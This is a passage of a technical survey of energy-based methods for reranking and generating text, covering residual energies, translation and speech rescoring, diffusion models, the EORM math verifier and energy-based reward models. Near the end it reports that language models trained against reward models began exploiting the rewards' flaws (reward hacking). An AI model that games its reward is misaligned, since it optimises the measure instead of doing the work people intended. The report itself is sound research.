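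Their explanation is that the discriminator learns the regularities of machine text, which are simpler than those of human text, and classifies any text lacking these simpler regularities as human. Random text appeared in neither training class, so training did not constrain its energy. Ranking an arbitrary list by residual energy alone could therefore put gibberish first. Adding log p_LM protects against this because a language model assigns gibberish a very low probability.

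### Perplexity

Deng and colleagues trained on news articles and on fiction, using prompts of 120 tokens. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Lower perplexity is better, and it can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

Computing it for the combined model requires log Z. From the definition of the model, Z is the average of exp(-Ê) over the language model's samples. Let T_n be the logarithm of this average over n samples. On average T_n lies slightly below log Z, because the logarithm curves downwards, so using it makes the perplexity look too low. A second estimate, (2n - 1)T_n - 2(n - 1)T_{n-1}, lies slightly above log Z when n is large. The two estimates give a range for the perplexity, shown here for test texts:

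| Model | Parameters | News | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 203M | 17.57 | 18.29 |
| Larger language model | 408M | 15.74 | 16.99 |
| Base plus left-to-right energy | 203M + 203M | 15.57–15.58 | 16.98–17.00 |
| Base plus bidirectional energy | 203M + 125M | 14.61–14.64 | not given |
| Base plus large energy from RoBERTa | 203M + 355M | 13.97–14.00 | 15.33–15.36 |

With a left-to-right network, the combined model was about as good as a single language model of the same total size. The clear gain came from a bidirectional network, which can represent each word using the words after it as well as those before it. A language model can't do this while it is still generating the text. RoBERTa had trained on additional text, which may explain part of the lead in the last row. The smaller bidirectional network had not, and it still beat the larger language model.

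The gain also held against a stronger baseline. A 24-layer language model with 408 million parameters scored 13.92 on news, while a 24-layer base model plus a bidirectional energy, with about the same number of parameters, scored 12.38–12.42.

The ranges are narrow, but they come from 100,000 samples of a vastly larger set. The bounds also hold only for sufficiently large n. Deng and colleagues checked them at the last token, where they could sum over the whole vocabulary exactly, and found close agreement. This check doesn't cover earlier positions, where more tokens remain to be generated and the estimated gains are larger.

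### What readers preferred

Deng and colleagues also asked raters which of two continuations of the same news prompt was better. The table gives the percentage of 333 prompts on which more raters chose the second option than the first, so ties count against the second option.

| First option | Second option | Second preferred | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model | Base plus left-to-right energy | 52.9% | 0.16 |
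| Base language model | Base plus bidirectional energy | 56.3% | 0.015 |
| Base language model | Base plus large energy from RoBERTa | 58.9% | 0.0008 |
| Larger language model | Base plus large energy from RoBERTa | 59.9% | 0.0002 |
| Base language model | Larger language model | 46.8% | 0.88 |
| 24-layer base plus large energy from RoBERTa | Human text | 55.2% | 0.036 |

Choosing text by energy produced a modest but measurable improvement, while lower perplexity did not reliably produce one. The larger language model's perplexity on news was almost two points lower than the base model's, yet raters did not clearly prefer its text. Deng and colleagues suspect that left-to-right models leave artefacts that people easily detect and which outweigh the gains in perplexity.

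*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text*, a longer account of the same work, tested the output with a different discriminator trained on text from other generators. This discriminator mistook 17.8% of the base model's samples and 31.8% of the resampled ones for human text. The correction therefore did more than exploit quirks of the discriminator it used.

Most of the improvement seems to come from rejecting bad samples. The samples with the highest energy mostly contained repeated phrases, a common fault of language models at the time. The loss treats the two classes symmetrically, so a network can reduce it by learning to recognize machine text without learning much about good writing. A weak language model's text is easy to recognize, but there may be no good sample to select, since resampling can only return texts that the language model proposes.

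### Text from other generators

A residual energy corrects one particular language model. Using it to rank another model's answers requires the discriminator to generalise to that model's text. Bakhtin and colleagues tested this by changing the generator's architecture, its training texts or both. All figures are accuracies on equal numbers of human and machine texts, so guessing gives 50%.

A left-to-right transformer discriminator reached 91.7% on books, 88.4% on news and 76.4% on Wikipedia when the test generator differed from the original only in its random seed. Using the generator's own log-likelihood as the score gave only 57.1%, 50.8% and 50.5%. On news and Wikipedia, then, the probability a language model assigned to a text was almost useless for telling human writing from the output of a similar model.

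Discriminators lost only some of their accuracy when tested on text from a generator with a different architecture. On Wikipedia, a discriminator trained on text from a small transformer reached 87.9% accuracy on that generator's text and 86.5% on text from a convolutional one. When the discriminator was trained on the convolutional generator's text instead, accuracy fell from 92.9% on that generator to 81.2% on the transformer.

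Testing on different subject matter lowered accuracy much more. A discriminator trained on books was only 63.5% accurate on news and 59.1% on Wikipedia. A discriminator trained on all three collections reached 90.4% on books, 88.5% on news and 80.9% on Wikipedia, close to or above the accuracy of a discriminator trained only on the collection being tested.

The hardest test used texts that GPT-2 had written without a prompt. The discriminator had seen neither GPT-2's output nor the web pages on which it was trained:

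| GPT-2 size | Top-k samples | Unrestricted samples |
|---|---|---|
| 137M | 93.3% | 66.0% |
| 380M | 88.2% | 55.1% |
| 762M | 83.9% | 64.0% |
| 1,542M | 79.2% | 61.3% |

The sampling method used with GPT-2 affected the discriminator's accuracy more than the model's size did. Fine-tuning the discriminator on text from the smallest GPT-2 raised its accuracy on text from the largest to 90.2% for top-k samples and 91.8% for unrestricted ones. A discriminator can therefore transfer between related generators, but a change of topic or sampling method can make its energy nearly uninformative. These generators date from 2019 or earlier, so the accuracies don't carry over to current models.

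### Reranking translations by BLEU

A discriminator learns to recognise human-like text, which is not always the quality that matters. In *Energy-Based Reranking*, Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2021) trained an energy on BLEU, the measure they wanted to improve. BLEU scores a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation.

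Translation systems commonly use beam search, which approximates the model's most likely translation by extending several partial translations in parallel and keeping the most probable ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues noticed that random samples from the same model included some with much higher BLEU scores than the beam-search output. The model could therefore already generate better translations, but they still had to be identified, because ordinary training makes the reference translations probable without teaching the model to rank its own translations by BLEU.

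An oracle that compares every sample with the reference could always pick the best one, so its BLEU score is the upper limit for any reranker that chooses one sample per sentence. A real system has no reference when it translates, so it must use the energy to predict which sample would score well.

They trained it with a margin loss on pairs of sampled translations of the same sentence. In general form, such a loss is

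max(0, m + E(better) - E(worse))

where "better" means a higher BLEU score and m is the required margin. Suppose m is 1, the better translation has energy 2 and the worse one has energy 1.5. The loss is 1.5, and a training step lowers the first energy and raises the second. Once the better translation's energy is at least 1 below the other's, the loss is zero.

This loss compares two candidates for the same input, as reranking does, unlike a classifier's cross-entropy. The energy is trained to give the desired order directly rather than to correct the language model, so it doesn't need log p_LM added to it. However, exp(-E) no longer estimates a probability. The energy was also trained only on the translation model's samples, so it may be unreliable on very different candidates.

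Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried two energies, which they call marginal and joint, though these terms have different meanings in JEM. The marginal energy scores the translation alone. The joint energy scores the source sentence and translation together, so only it can penalise a fluent sentence for mistranslating the source.

Reranking with the joint version improved a transformer translation model on three tasks:

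| Translation task | Gain in BLEU |
|---|---|
| German to English (IWSLT 2014) | 3.7 |
| Sinhala to English | 3.37 |
| English to German (WMT 2016) | 1.4 |

These gains are substantial and required no change to the translation model, though they vary considerably between tasks. They are also measured in BLEU, the same score that guided training, so they may reflect a closer match to the reference wording rather than a better translation.

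In *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021) trained a reranker on the whole candidate list at once instead of on pairs. It learns to predict how BLEU, or another chosen measure, is distributed over a beam-search list. The reranker improved on beam search by up to 4 BLEU across four translation directions, and combining it with earlier rerankers based on language-model scores improved results further. Because it had hundreds of millions of parameters, Lee et al. used pretraining and extra artificial data to help it generalise.

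### Rescoring speech transcripts

Speech recognisers also produce lists of candidates. A full energy is appropriate here because the candidates come from the recogniser, not from a language model. In *Exploring Energy-based Language Models with Different Architectures and Training Methods*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2023) trained energy models on Mandarin transcripts and ranked the candidates by a weighted combination of the recogniser's score, the energy model's score and the sentence length. The table compares their best energy model for each dataset with fine-tuned GPT-2, an ordinary language model, by the percentage of wrong characters.

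| Test | No language model | Fine-tuned GPT-2 | Best energy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISHELL-1, matching recogniser | 4.76% | 3.11% | 3.11% |
| AISHELL-1, recogniser from another dataset | 5.14% | 3.33% | 3.34% |
| WenetSpeech, internet audio | 9.69% | 8.82% | 8.81% |
| WenetSpeech, meetings | 17.91% | 15.52% | 15.47% |

Rescoring helped on every test, but the energy model was significantly better than GPT-2, an ordinary language model, only on the meetings, and by just 0.05 points.

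The training method also affected the results. On AISHELL-1, noise-contrastive estimation worked better when the noise model kept learning during training. Maximum-likelihood training, which requires samples from the energy model, was unstable and usually gave worse results. On WenetSpeech, it did not converge.

### Energies inside diffusion language models

More recent work applies residual energies during generation. A masked diffusion language model starts with every token hidden and reveals the text over many steps. At each step it predicts all the hidden tokens in parallel, then keeps some predictions and hides the rest again. Within a step, it chooses each token independently of the others, which causes errors.

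Suppose two hidden tokens should read "Los Angeles" half the time and "New York" the other half. Sampling them independently gives "Los York" or "New Angeles" half the time. An energy that scores the complete text can be used to reject these combinations. With a perfect energy, an error remains only if every candidate is wrong, which happens a quarter of the time with two candidates and once in 256 cases with eight.

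Xu, Geffner and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation*, added such a correction to a pretrained diffusion model. Write m for the partly hidden text and p_diff for the diffusion model. Then

p(x|m) = p_diff(x|m) exp(-Ê(x,m)) / Z(m)

This has the same form as Deng and colleagues' model, but the correction applies at every step. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025), a survey, divides a step into four parts:

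1. Draw several complete texts from the diffusion model.
2. Compute the energy of each text.
3. Choose one at random with weights exp(-Ê).
4. Use the chosen text to produce the next, less hidden version.

Xu and colleagues obtained the energy in two ways. One was to train a network to distinguish the real text from the diffusion model's guesses. The other needed no training and used an ordinary left-to-right language model, p_AR, in place of the unknown human distribution:

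Ê(x,m) = log p_diff(x|m) - log p_AR(x)

This is again the density ratio, up to a constant shared by all candidates at that step. The diffusion model proposes the tokens in parallel, and resampling with this quantity gives approximate samples from the left-to-right model.

On held-out web text, the trained energy lowered the estimated perplexity from 23.83 to 21.52, and the left-to-right energy lowered it to 20.49. A variant that copied the tokens already revealed reached 17.58, almost the same as the left-to-right model's own 17.56, as expected because that model supplies the energy.

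Xu and colleagues also judged generated text by the perplexity that GPT-2 assigns to it, together with its entropy, a measure of diversity:

| Source of the text | Steps | Perplexity under GPT-2 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | none | 14.7 | 7.7 |
| Left-to-right model | 1,024 | 35.7 | 8.1 |
| Diffusion model | 1,024 | 42.6 | 7.6 |
| Diffusion plus trained energy | 512 | 42.5 | 7.6 |
| Diffusion plus trained energy | 1,024 | 25.5 | 7.3 |
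| Diffusion plus trained energy | 2,048 | 17.7 | 6.9 |

With the energy, the diffusion model needed half as many steps to reach the same perplexity and entropy. With more steps, its text came close to human text in perplexity but had much lower entropy. Part of the lower perplexity may therefore come from less varied writing.

The correction helped most in the early steps, when most tokens are still hidden and independent guesses are most likely to clash. Scoring two candidates per step, and only during the first fifth of the process, gave the best quality for a given running time. This made generation up to 1.3 times as fast at equal quality. Correcting the text during generation thus required far fewer candidates than the 10,000 that Deng and colleagues used.

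*Unified Energy for Invariant and Independent Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a successor, Uni-EDLM, that always keeps the lowest-energy candidate during the steps it corrects. Each of those steps is therefore reranking, and the method loses the guarantee that, with enough candidates, the chosen text follows the combined model's distribution.

### Other descendants of the residual energy

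*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) groups residual energy models with diffusion language models as methods that refine all positions of a text together. That description fits Xu and colleagues' method better than Deng and colleagues', in which the language model still writes every candidate from left to right. *Entriever* (2025) applies energies to dialogue systems that look up facts. Its energy scores how well several pieces of knowledge together suit the conversation, and the paper compares residual and non-residual versions.

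A learned energy doesn't always help in choosing between candidates. *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) tested this on a small energy-based transformer with 45 million parameters. Choosing the lowest-energy candidate out of eight reduced perplexity by only 0.020%, to 44.180, on a test set of 7.4 million tokens. Training had lowered both the model's average energy and its perplexity, so a fall in both doesn't show that the energy will be useful for ranking the finished model's candidates.

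The residual form also describes a common way of fine-tuning language models. Developers reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its original distribution p_0. The ideal result is

p(x|q) = p_0(x|q) exp(R(q,x)/β) / Z(q)

where R is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The residual energy is -R/β, so a high reward means a low energy. Dai and Du treat this fine-tuned model and a verifier that selects among samples as two ways of using the same kind of combined energy. Fine-tuning pays the cost of the search once, during training, while selection pays it again for every prompt.

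## Ranking chains of reasoning: the Energy Outcome Reward Model

In *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) introduced the Energy Outcome Reward Model (EORM), a verifier that selects among sampled answers to mathematics problems. (They are not the Jiang and colleagues who developed EB-JDAT.) A language model writes many step-by-step solutions, or chains of thought, to the same problem. EORM gives each solution an energy meant to track correctness, then takes the final answer from the solution with the lowest energy.

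In their May 2025 abstract, Jiang and colleagues describe the method as "interpreting discriminator output logits as negative energies", and they cite Grathwohl and colleagues for the idea. EORM uses the JEM interpretation to rerank text less directly than this description suggests, because its network outputs a single number rather than logits for separate classes, and its loss is the usual one for reward models with the sign of the score reversed.

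"Outcome" means that the training labels record only whether the final answer is right. Process reward models need a label for every step, which costs much more. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) challenges the assumption that finer-grained supervision is always better, so using only outcome labels may not be a disadvantage.

### The encoder and its training data

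EORM computes the energy E(q,x) of a solution x to a question q as follows:

1. Join the question and the solution, split the text into tokens with GPT-2's tokeniser, and put a special token in front.
2. Turn each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
3. Pass the vectors through two transformer encoder layers with four attention heads each, so that every position can use the text on both sides of it.
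4. Take the resulting vector at the special token and feed it to a small network that outputs one number, the energy.

These dimensions imply roughly 600 million parameters, about two-thirds of them in the two layers. EORM is therefore less than a tenth of the size of the language models whose solutions it ranks. Small encoders can also work well in other settings. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) reports that bidirectional models with as few as 400 million parameters rivalled reward models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety preferences.

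The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generated the solutions: Mistral, Llama 2, DeepSeekMath, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Jiang and colleagues sampled 256 solutions per problem and kept all of them, right or wrong, for a total of about 14.96 million. The benchmarks include the correct answers, so nobody had to label the solutions by hand. Training EORM took about 36 hours on four H100 GPUs.

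The labels have an obvious weakness, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

### One pair, worked through

For each problem, the loss compares every correct solution x₊ with every incorrect one x₋ and averages

log(1 + exp(E(q,x₊) - E(q,x₋)))

over the pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss. It comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons in which each item has a positive strength, and an item wins with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. With exp(-E) as the strength, the probability of preferring the correct solution is

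exp(-E(q,x₊)) / (exp(-E(q,x₊)) + exp(-E(q,x₋)))

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

If a correct solution has energy 0.5 and an incorrect one has energy -0.3, their order is wrong, because the correct solution should have the lower energy. The model assigns probability 0.31 to the correct solution being the better of the two, and the loss is 1.17. The loss has derivative 0.69 with respect to the correct solution's energy and -0.69 with respect to the incorrect one's, so a training step lowers the first energy and raises the second. Once the energies reach -1 and 1, the loss is 0.13 and the derivatives have magnitude 0.12. Pairs that the model orders wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin, therefore affect training the most.

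A problem with 100 correct and 156 incorrect solutions yields 15,600 pairs. The training algorithm skips problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect, which yield no pairs.

### Accuracy with 256 candidates

For the main test, each language model wrote 256 solutions to every test problem and EORM picked one. The table gives the percentage of problems with a correct final answer. "Held out" refers to a version of EORM trained only on solutions from the other four models.

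| Language model | GSM8K, base score | GSM8K, EORM held out | GSM8K, EORM | MATH, base score | MATH, EORM held out | MATH, EORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.9 | 76.0 | 91.0 | 12.9 | 23.0 | 48.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 38.5 | 75.6 | 2.5 | 7.8 | 21.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 76.6 | 90.7 | 28.9 | 51.6 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

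The gains over the base scores are very large for the weaker models. But the base scores come from the language models without reranking, while EORM chose among 256 solutions. The other entries in the paper's main comparison are different models, many of them versions of the same base model with extra mathematical training, such as MetaMath and WizardMath. The comparison lists no sample counts for them, so it doesn't show that any of them also chose among 256 solutions.

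Majority voting and an ordinary outcome verifier would have been more informative baselines. Majority voting takes the most common final answer among the samples and needs no trained verifier. The outcome verifier would be trained with cross-entropy on the same labels. The main comparison includes neither baseline at any number of samples.

Voting alone could plausibly account for much of the gain. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and no single wrong answer appears in more than 20%, a vote among 256 attempts will almost always find the right answer, though a single attempt usually fails. According to the abstract, EORM can match or exceed "brute-force sampling", but that claim needs a comparison with voting on the same candidates.

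EORM did not always score highest among the methods it was compared with. On GSM8K, DeepSeekMath-RL, a version of DeepSeekMath trained with reinforcement learning, reached 88.2%, while EORM with the base DeepSeekMath reached 84.2%. On MATH, the Mistral version of WizardMath reached 55.4%, compared with 48.8% for EORM with Mistral.

In a second experiment, on harder or unfamiliar problems, Jiang and colleagues did give every method the same number of samples, 64 per question. The problems came from two American competitions (AIME 2024 and AMC) and two entrance examinations (the SAT and China's Gaokao). EORM had not trained on any of these.

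| Method | Llama 3, average accuracy | Qwen 2.5, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 37.2% | 61.1% |
| TTRL | 46.5% | 73.5% |
| DART-Math | 47.8% | not given |
| EORM, held out | 40.5% | 64.4% |
| EORM | 49.9% | 74.3% |

TTRL applies reinforcement learning to the language model at test time, and DART-Math is a language model trained on extra solutions to difficult problems. EORM had the highest average with both models, though TTRL scored higher on AMC with Llama 3 (32.5% against 28.9%). Some of the differences come from only a few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so the rise from 3.3% to 10.0% with Llama 3 means three correct answers instead of one.

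### Solutions from an unseen model

The held-out results show how much EORM depends on having seen the language model's own writing. With Mistral's solutions in the training data, it reached 91.0% on GSM8K. Without them, it reached 76.0%. With Llama 3, the held-out version stayed at the base score of 76.6%. (The paper's prose reports a rise from 42.9% here, but that is Mistral's base score.)

EORM raised accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 29.3 points across the five language models when its training data included the target model's solutions, and by 15.0 points when it did not. On MATH, the gains were 23.0 and 8.8 points. Leaving out one language model also shrinks the training set, but the set still contains millions of solutions, so the loss of data seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

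Jiang and colleagues stress that the held-out version nearly always improves on the base score, and they conclude that EORM learns general signs of valid reasoning. The results give this conclusion some support, since Llama 3's accuracy on MATH rose from 28.9% to 51.6% with a verifier that was not trained on its solutions. Jiang and colleagues attribute the held-out version's lower accuracy to each language model's characteristic errors and style, which a verifier trained on that model's solutions can use.

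The second experiment shows this dependence more clearly. Both versions of EORM were tested on new problems, and they differed only in whether the verifier had been trained on the language model's solutions to other problems. Without that training, the average gain fell from 12.7 points to 3.3 with Llama 3 and from 13.2 to 3.3 with Qwen 2.5, and EORM did worse than TTRL with both models. Anyone who wants the larger gains with a new language model should expect to generate and label a set of its solutions first.

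### A reward model with the sign reversed

Unlike JEM, EORM has no list of class logits from which to derive joint and marginal energies. Jiang and colleagues state in their appendix that EORM outputs the energy directly, that this number is not a class logit in the usual sense, and that the model computes neither the probability of "correct" nor the distribution of texts. The abstract's description fits what inspired EORM better than how it is built.

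The appendix proves that adding an arbitrary function E₀(x) to the joint energy -f_k(x), where f_k(x) is the classifier's logit for class k, leaves the class probabilities unchanged. JEM is the case where E₀ is zero. The proof is correct, but it only restates the fact that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax.

EORM's actual loss has a more familiar relative. Developers who fine-tune language models on human preferences first train a reward model R, which should give the preferred answer of each pair a higher score. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, write out the standard loss for one pair:

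-log σ(R(q,x₊) - R(q,x₋))

where σ is the sigmoid. Now set R = -E. The expression becomes -log σ(E(q,x₋) - E(q,x₊)), which equals log(1 + exp(E(q,x₊) - E(q,x₋))). This is EORM's loss exactly. The gradients are therefore the same too, and the solution with the lowest energy is the one with the highest reward. Anyone could flip the sign of EORM's output and call it a reward model without changing a single choice it makes.

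The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the Bradley-Terry reward model the most common kind. EORM differs from the usual version in two ways, neither of which involves energy. Its pairs come from checking final answers rather than from people's comparisons, and it uses a small encoder, whereas most reward models adapt a large language model.

### What the ideal energy measures

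The loss also determines what EORM would learn with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network. Write p₊(x|q) for the distribution of correct solutions to a question and p₋(x|q) for that of incorrect ones. If one solution of a pair is correct and the other is not, the odds that a is the correct one and b the incorrect one are

p₊(a|q) p₋(b|q) / (p₊(b|q) p₋(a|q))

The model predicts these odds as exp(E(q,b) - E(q,a)), and the loss is smallest when the prediction is right for every pair. That requires

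E(q,x) = -log( p₊(x|q) / p₋(x|q) ) + c(q)

where c(q) can be any number that depends only on the question.

Suppose a network can recognise only whether a solution checks its result at the end. If 60% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones do so, the ratio is 3 for solutions with a check and 0.5 for those without. With c(q) = 0, the energies are -1.10 and 0.69. If exactly one of two solutions is correct and only one has a check, the energy difference of 1.79 corresponds to odds of 6 to 1 that the one with the check is correct.

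The log-ratio in this formula is the logit of an ideal correct/incorrect classifier, up to a constant shared by all solutions to the question. The ideal energy therefore ranks the candidates as that classifier's log-odds would, and how common a solution is does not by itself affect its rank.

This changes the meaning of the formula p(x) = exp(-E(x))/Z, with which Jiang and colleagues introduce their method. They write that the lowest energy identifies the "most probable (preferred)" solution, which is true under the distribution that the formula defines. But that distribution is proportional to a ratio of two densities, and nothing in the training makes it resemble the distribution of solutions that people or language models write.

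### One free constant per question

The term c(q) is the only part of the ideal energy that the loss doesn't determine. Adding 10 to the energies of all the solutions to one question leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the loss and the chosen solution stay the same. But in an ordinary two-class softmax classifier, each *candidate* has its own free constant. EORM avoids this problem because its loss compares candidates with each other, not because it reads logits as energies.

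The constant does matter when energies are compared across problems. Suppose the correct and incorrect solutions to one problem have energies -1 and 1, and those to another have 9 and 11. Both pairs have a loss of 0.13, and bringing their levels together would not reduce it. A rule that accepts any solution with negative energy would therefore accept the correct solution to the first problem but reject the correct solution to the second. The same difficulty affects a system that uses the energy to decide when to draw more samples or decline to answer. An ordinary verifier with one logit and a cross-entropy loss avoids this difficulty in principle, because adding a constant to its logit changes the loss.

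All questions share the network's weights, so a trained EORM's energy levels may differ less between questions than they do in this example, but the loss doesn't control them. Jiang and colleagues list calibrating the energies to express confidence as future work.

### The case for the energy view

Jiang and colleagues give several reasons for thinking in terms of energy. Every possible solution has an energy, and correct solutions have low energies. Several solutions can have low energy at once, which suits problems with more than one valid method. Choosing a solution requires neither the partition function nor the sampling procedures that make generative energy-based models difficult to train. Although the labels cover only the final answer, the energies might also reflect the quality of the reasoning, because sound steps tend to produce right answers.

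These are advantages over training a full density model, but not over a reward model, which can also give high scores to several solutions and has no partition function to avoid. The appendix argues that reward models for guiding reasoning often learn an absolute score by regression, whereas EORM learns differences. But the common kind of reward model, Bradley-Terry, also learns differences.

The suggestion about reasoning quality is more interesting, but the paper supports it with only one case study from GSM8K, which is too little to establish it. Jiang and colleagues propose that EORM might give a higher energy to a solution in which two errors happen to cancel than to a sound derivation. The loss doesn't directly train EORM to do this, because it treats both solutions as correct and never compares two correct ones. It could still happen if flawed steps of that kind usually lead to wrong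 answers elsewhere in the data.

An energy could be more useful than a plain score when combined with another distribution. The residual models of the previous section multiply a language model's probability by exp(-Ê), and EORM's output could be used in the same way, although the reranking experiments don't do this.

### Classifier logits and preference order

In *ThoughtProbe*, Wang and Xu (2025) give a proof that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary classifier's logit ranks candidates as well as a Bradley-Terry score does, because a candidate with a higher logit also has a higher Bradley-Terry reward. They credit the result to earlier work by Sun, Shen and Ton.

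Their proof treats classification as a contest against a random opponent j. It sets the probability that x belongs to the positive class equal to its average chance of winning:

p(positive|x) = ⟨σ(R(x) - R(j))⟩

with the average taken over opponents. Each term rises with R(x), so the average does too. The logit in turn rises with the probability. Two candidates that face the same opponents therefore have the same order by logit as by reward.

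Suppose the opponents have rewards 0 and 2 with equal frequency. A candidate with reward 1 wins half the time, so its logit is 0. A candidate with reward 3 wins with probability 0.84, so its logit is 1.67. The logits rank the two candidates in the same order as the rewards, but the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.67.

The result assumes that the label behaves like the outcome of such a contest, which a correct/incorrect label need not do. It also assumes that the candidates face the same opponents, which is reasonable within one question but doubtful across questions. The logit in the proof is the single output of a logistic regression, which equals the log-odds. For a classifier with separate "correct" and "incorrect" logits, the proof therefore applies to the difference between the two and does not support ranking by the "correct" logit alone.

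Wang and Xu used the logit to guide a search. They trained a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations to recognise step-by-step reasoning, using responses to GSM8K questions that GPT-4o had sorted into correct reasoning and direct answers. The language model then wrote several continuations at a time, and the classifier chose which ones to extend. The search produced a pool of complete solutions for each question. The table gives four figures for GSM8K, three of which are for different ways of choosing an answer from the pool.

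| Language model | Right answer somewhere in the pool | Solution with the highest logit | Answer with the highest summed logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 85.4% | 27.8% | 38.2% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.7% | 11.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| Phi-1.5 | 84.3% | 21.7% | 37.4% | 36.2% |

Picking the response with the highest logit scored 7 to 15 points lower than a simple vote. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns an ideal classifier, because a real one can rank candidates badly. This classifier had also learned to tell reasoning from direct answers, which is easier than recognising correct reasoning. Correct responses did have higher logits on average than incorrect ones, but not by enough to make picking the highest logit better than voting. The lack of a vote in EORM's main comparison therefore matters, because a trained score can do worse than a method that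 doesn't use it.

Summing the logits of all solutions that reach the same answer did about as well as voting. With EORM's energies, the free constant doesn't affect which single solution ranks first, but it could change which answer has the largest sum, even within one question. Suppose three solutions give the answer 12, each with a reward of 1, and one gives 15 with a reward of 4. The sums are 3 and 4, so 15 wins. If we add 1 to every reward, which the Bradley-Terry loss allows, the sums become 6 and 5, so 12 wins. Summing exp(-E) avoids this problem because adding a constant to every energy multiplies every total by the same factor.

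### A distribution over rewards

Lochab and Zhang use a similar name, Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM), for a different construction. They start with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, which turns a prompt and a response into a vector e and then into a reward. On top of it they train a small network f(e,r) that takes the vector together with a possible reward r, and they define

p(r|e) = exp(f(e,r)) / Z(e)

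In EBRM, the energy -f(e,r) scores a possible reward r for a given response, so Z(e) is an integral over a single number. Low energy in EORM means a good solution, whereas in EBRM it means that the reward is plausible for the response, whether that reward is high or low.

People supply only preferences, so the training rewards come from the original reward model. Lochab and Zhang first discard the pairs that this model puts in the wrong order, about a quarter of the data. They then train f with a form of noise-contrastive estimation. For each response, f learns to distinguish the recorded reward, with a little noise added, from 768 alternatives drawn from a normal distribution around it. They add the noise because the recorded reward may be wrong.

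To score a new response, EBRM starts from the original reward and adjusts it by up to 50 gradient steps towards the most plausible value according to f. If the original reward lies outside the range from -2 to 2, the search starts from a random value inside that range. This procedure treats the absolute level of a reward as meaningful, although the original model's Bradley-Terry loss does not change when the same constant is added to every reward for a prompt.

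Modelling a distribution provides a measure of spread, which a single score cannot. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the learned distributions had an average variance of 3.14 for a set of open-ended chat responses and 1.58 for a set of reasoning tasks. Lochab and Zhang attribute the difference to the greater ambiguity of what counts as a good chat response.

The main experiments used a small reward model with 44 million parameters, and EBRM increased that number by about 3%. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each model chose the better response. RMB is a second benchmark, and its "best of several" tests require the model to find the best response in a list.

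| Test | Original reward model | EBRM |
|---|---|---|
| RMB, harmlessness, pairs | 52.1% | 58.1% |
| RMB, harmlessness, best of several | 36.8% | 39.4% |
| RMB, helpfulness, pairs | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| RMB, helpfulness, best of several | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| RewardBench, chat | 81.0% | 78.2% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| RewardBench, safety | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 67.5% | 68.5% |

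EBRM improved every score except the one for ordinary chat. Most of the improvements are modest, and the original model was weak. On several tests it got fewer than half of the pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

Lochab and Zhang also trained a language model to maximise each reward and judged its answers with a much larger reward model. The larger model's scores rose at first, then fell as training continued, a sign that the language model had begun to exploit flaws in the reward (reward hacking). This happened with every reward they tried, including EBRM, but with EBRM it began later and the scores peaked higher.

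## Next-token logits and the energy of a whole text

A language model produces logits for every token it writes, so we could treat those logits as negative energies and score an answer without training a separate network. At each step the model is a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, so the JEM construction applies to any single step. Combining steps is harder because each has a different input, and because next-token training doesn't determine the overall level of the logits at any step. Adding the same constant to all of a step's logits leaves the token probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

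### What a sum of raw logits measures

Write s_t for the context at step t, meaning the prompt q plus the tokens x_1 to x_{t-1}. Let f(s_t, v) be the logit of token v in that context and L(s_t) the log-sum-exp of all the logits there. By the softmax, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen token is L(s_t) - f(s_t, x_t). Rearranging gives

-f(s_t, x_t) = NLL(x_t) - L(s_t)

In JEM's terms, the left side is the joint energy of the context and its next token, and -L(s_t) is the marginal energy of the context. Summing over a whole text x gives

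-Σ_t f(s_t, x_t) = NLL(x) - Σ_t L(s_t)

The sum of a text's raw next-token logits is not its log-probability, because it also includes the sum of the log-normalizers at each token. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, describe this second sum as a log-partition along the sequence. Unlike an ordinary partition function, which depends only on the prompt, it also depends on the answer, so it doesn't cancel when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

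Suppose a model writes two-word texts and has only two options at each step. The first word is "very" (logit 2) or "quite" (logit 1). After "very", the logits of "good" and "bad" are 1 and 0. After "quite", they are 5 and 4.

| | "very good" | "quite good" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw logits | 3 | 6 |
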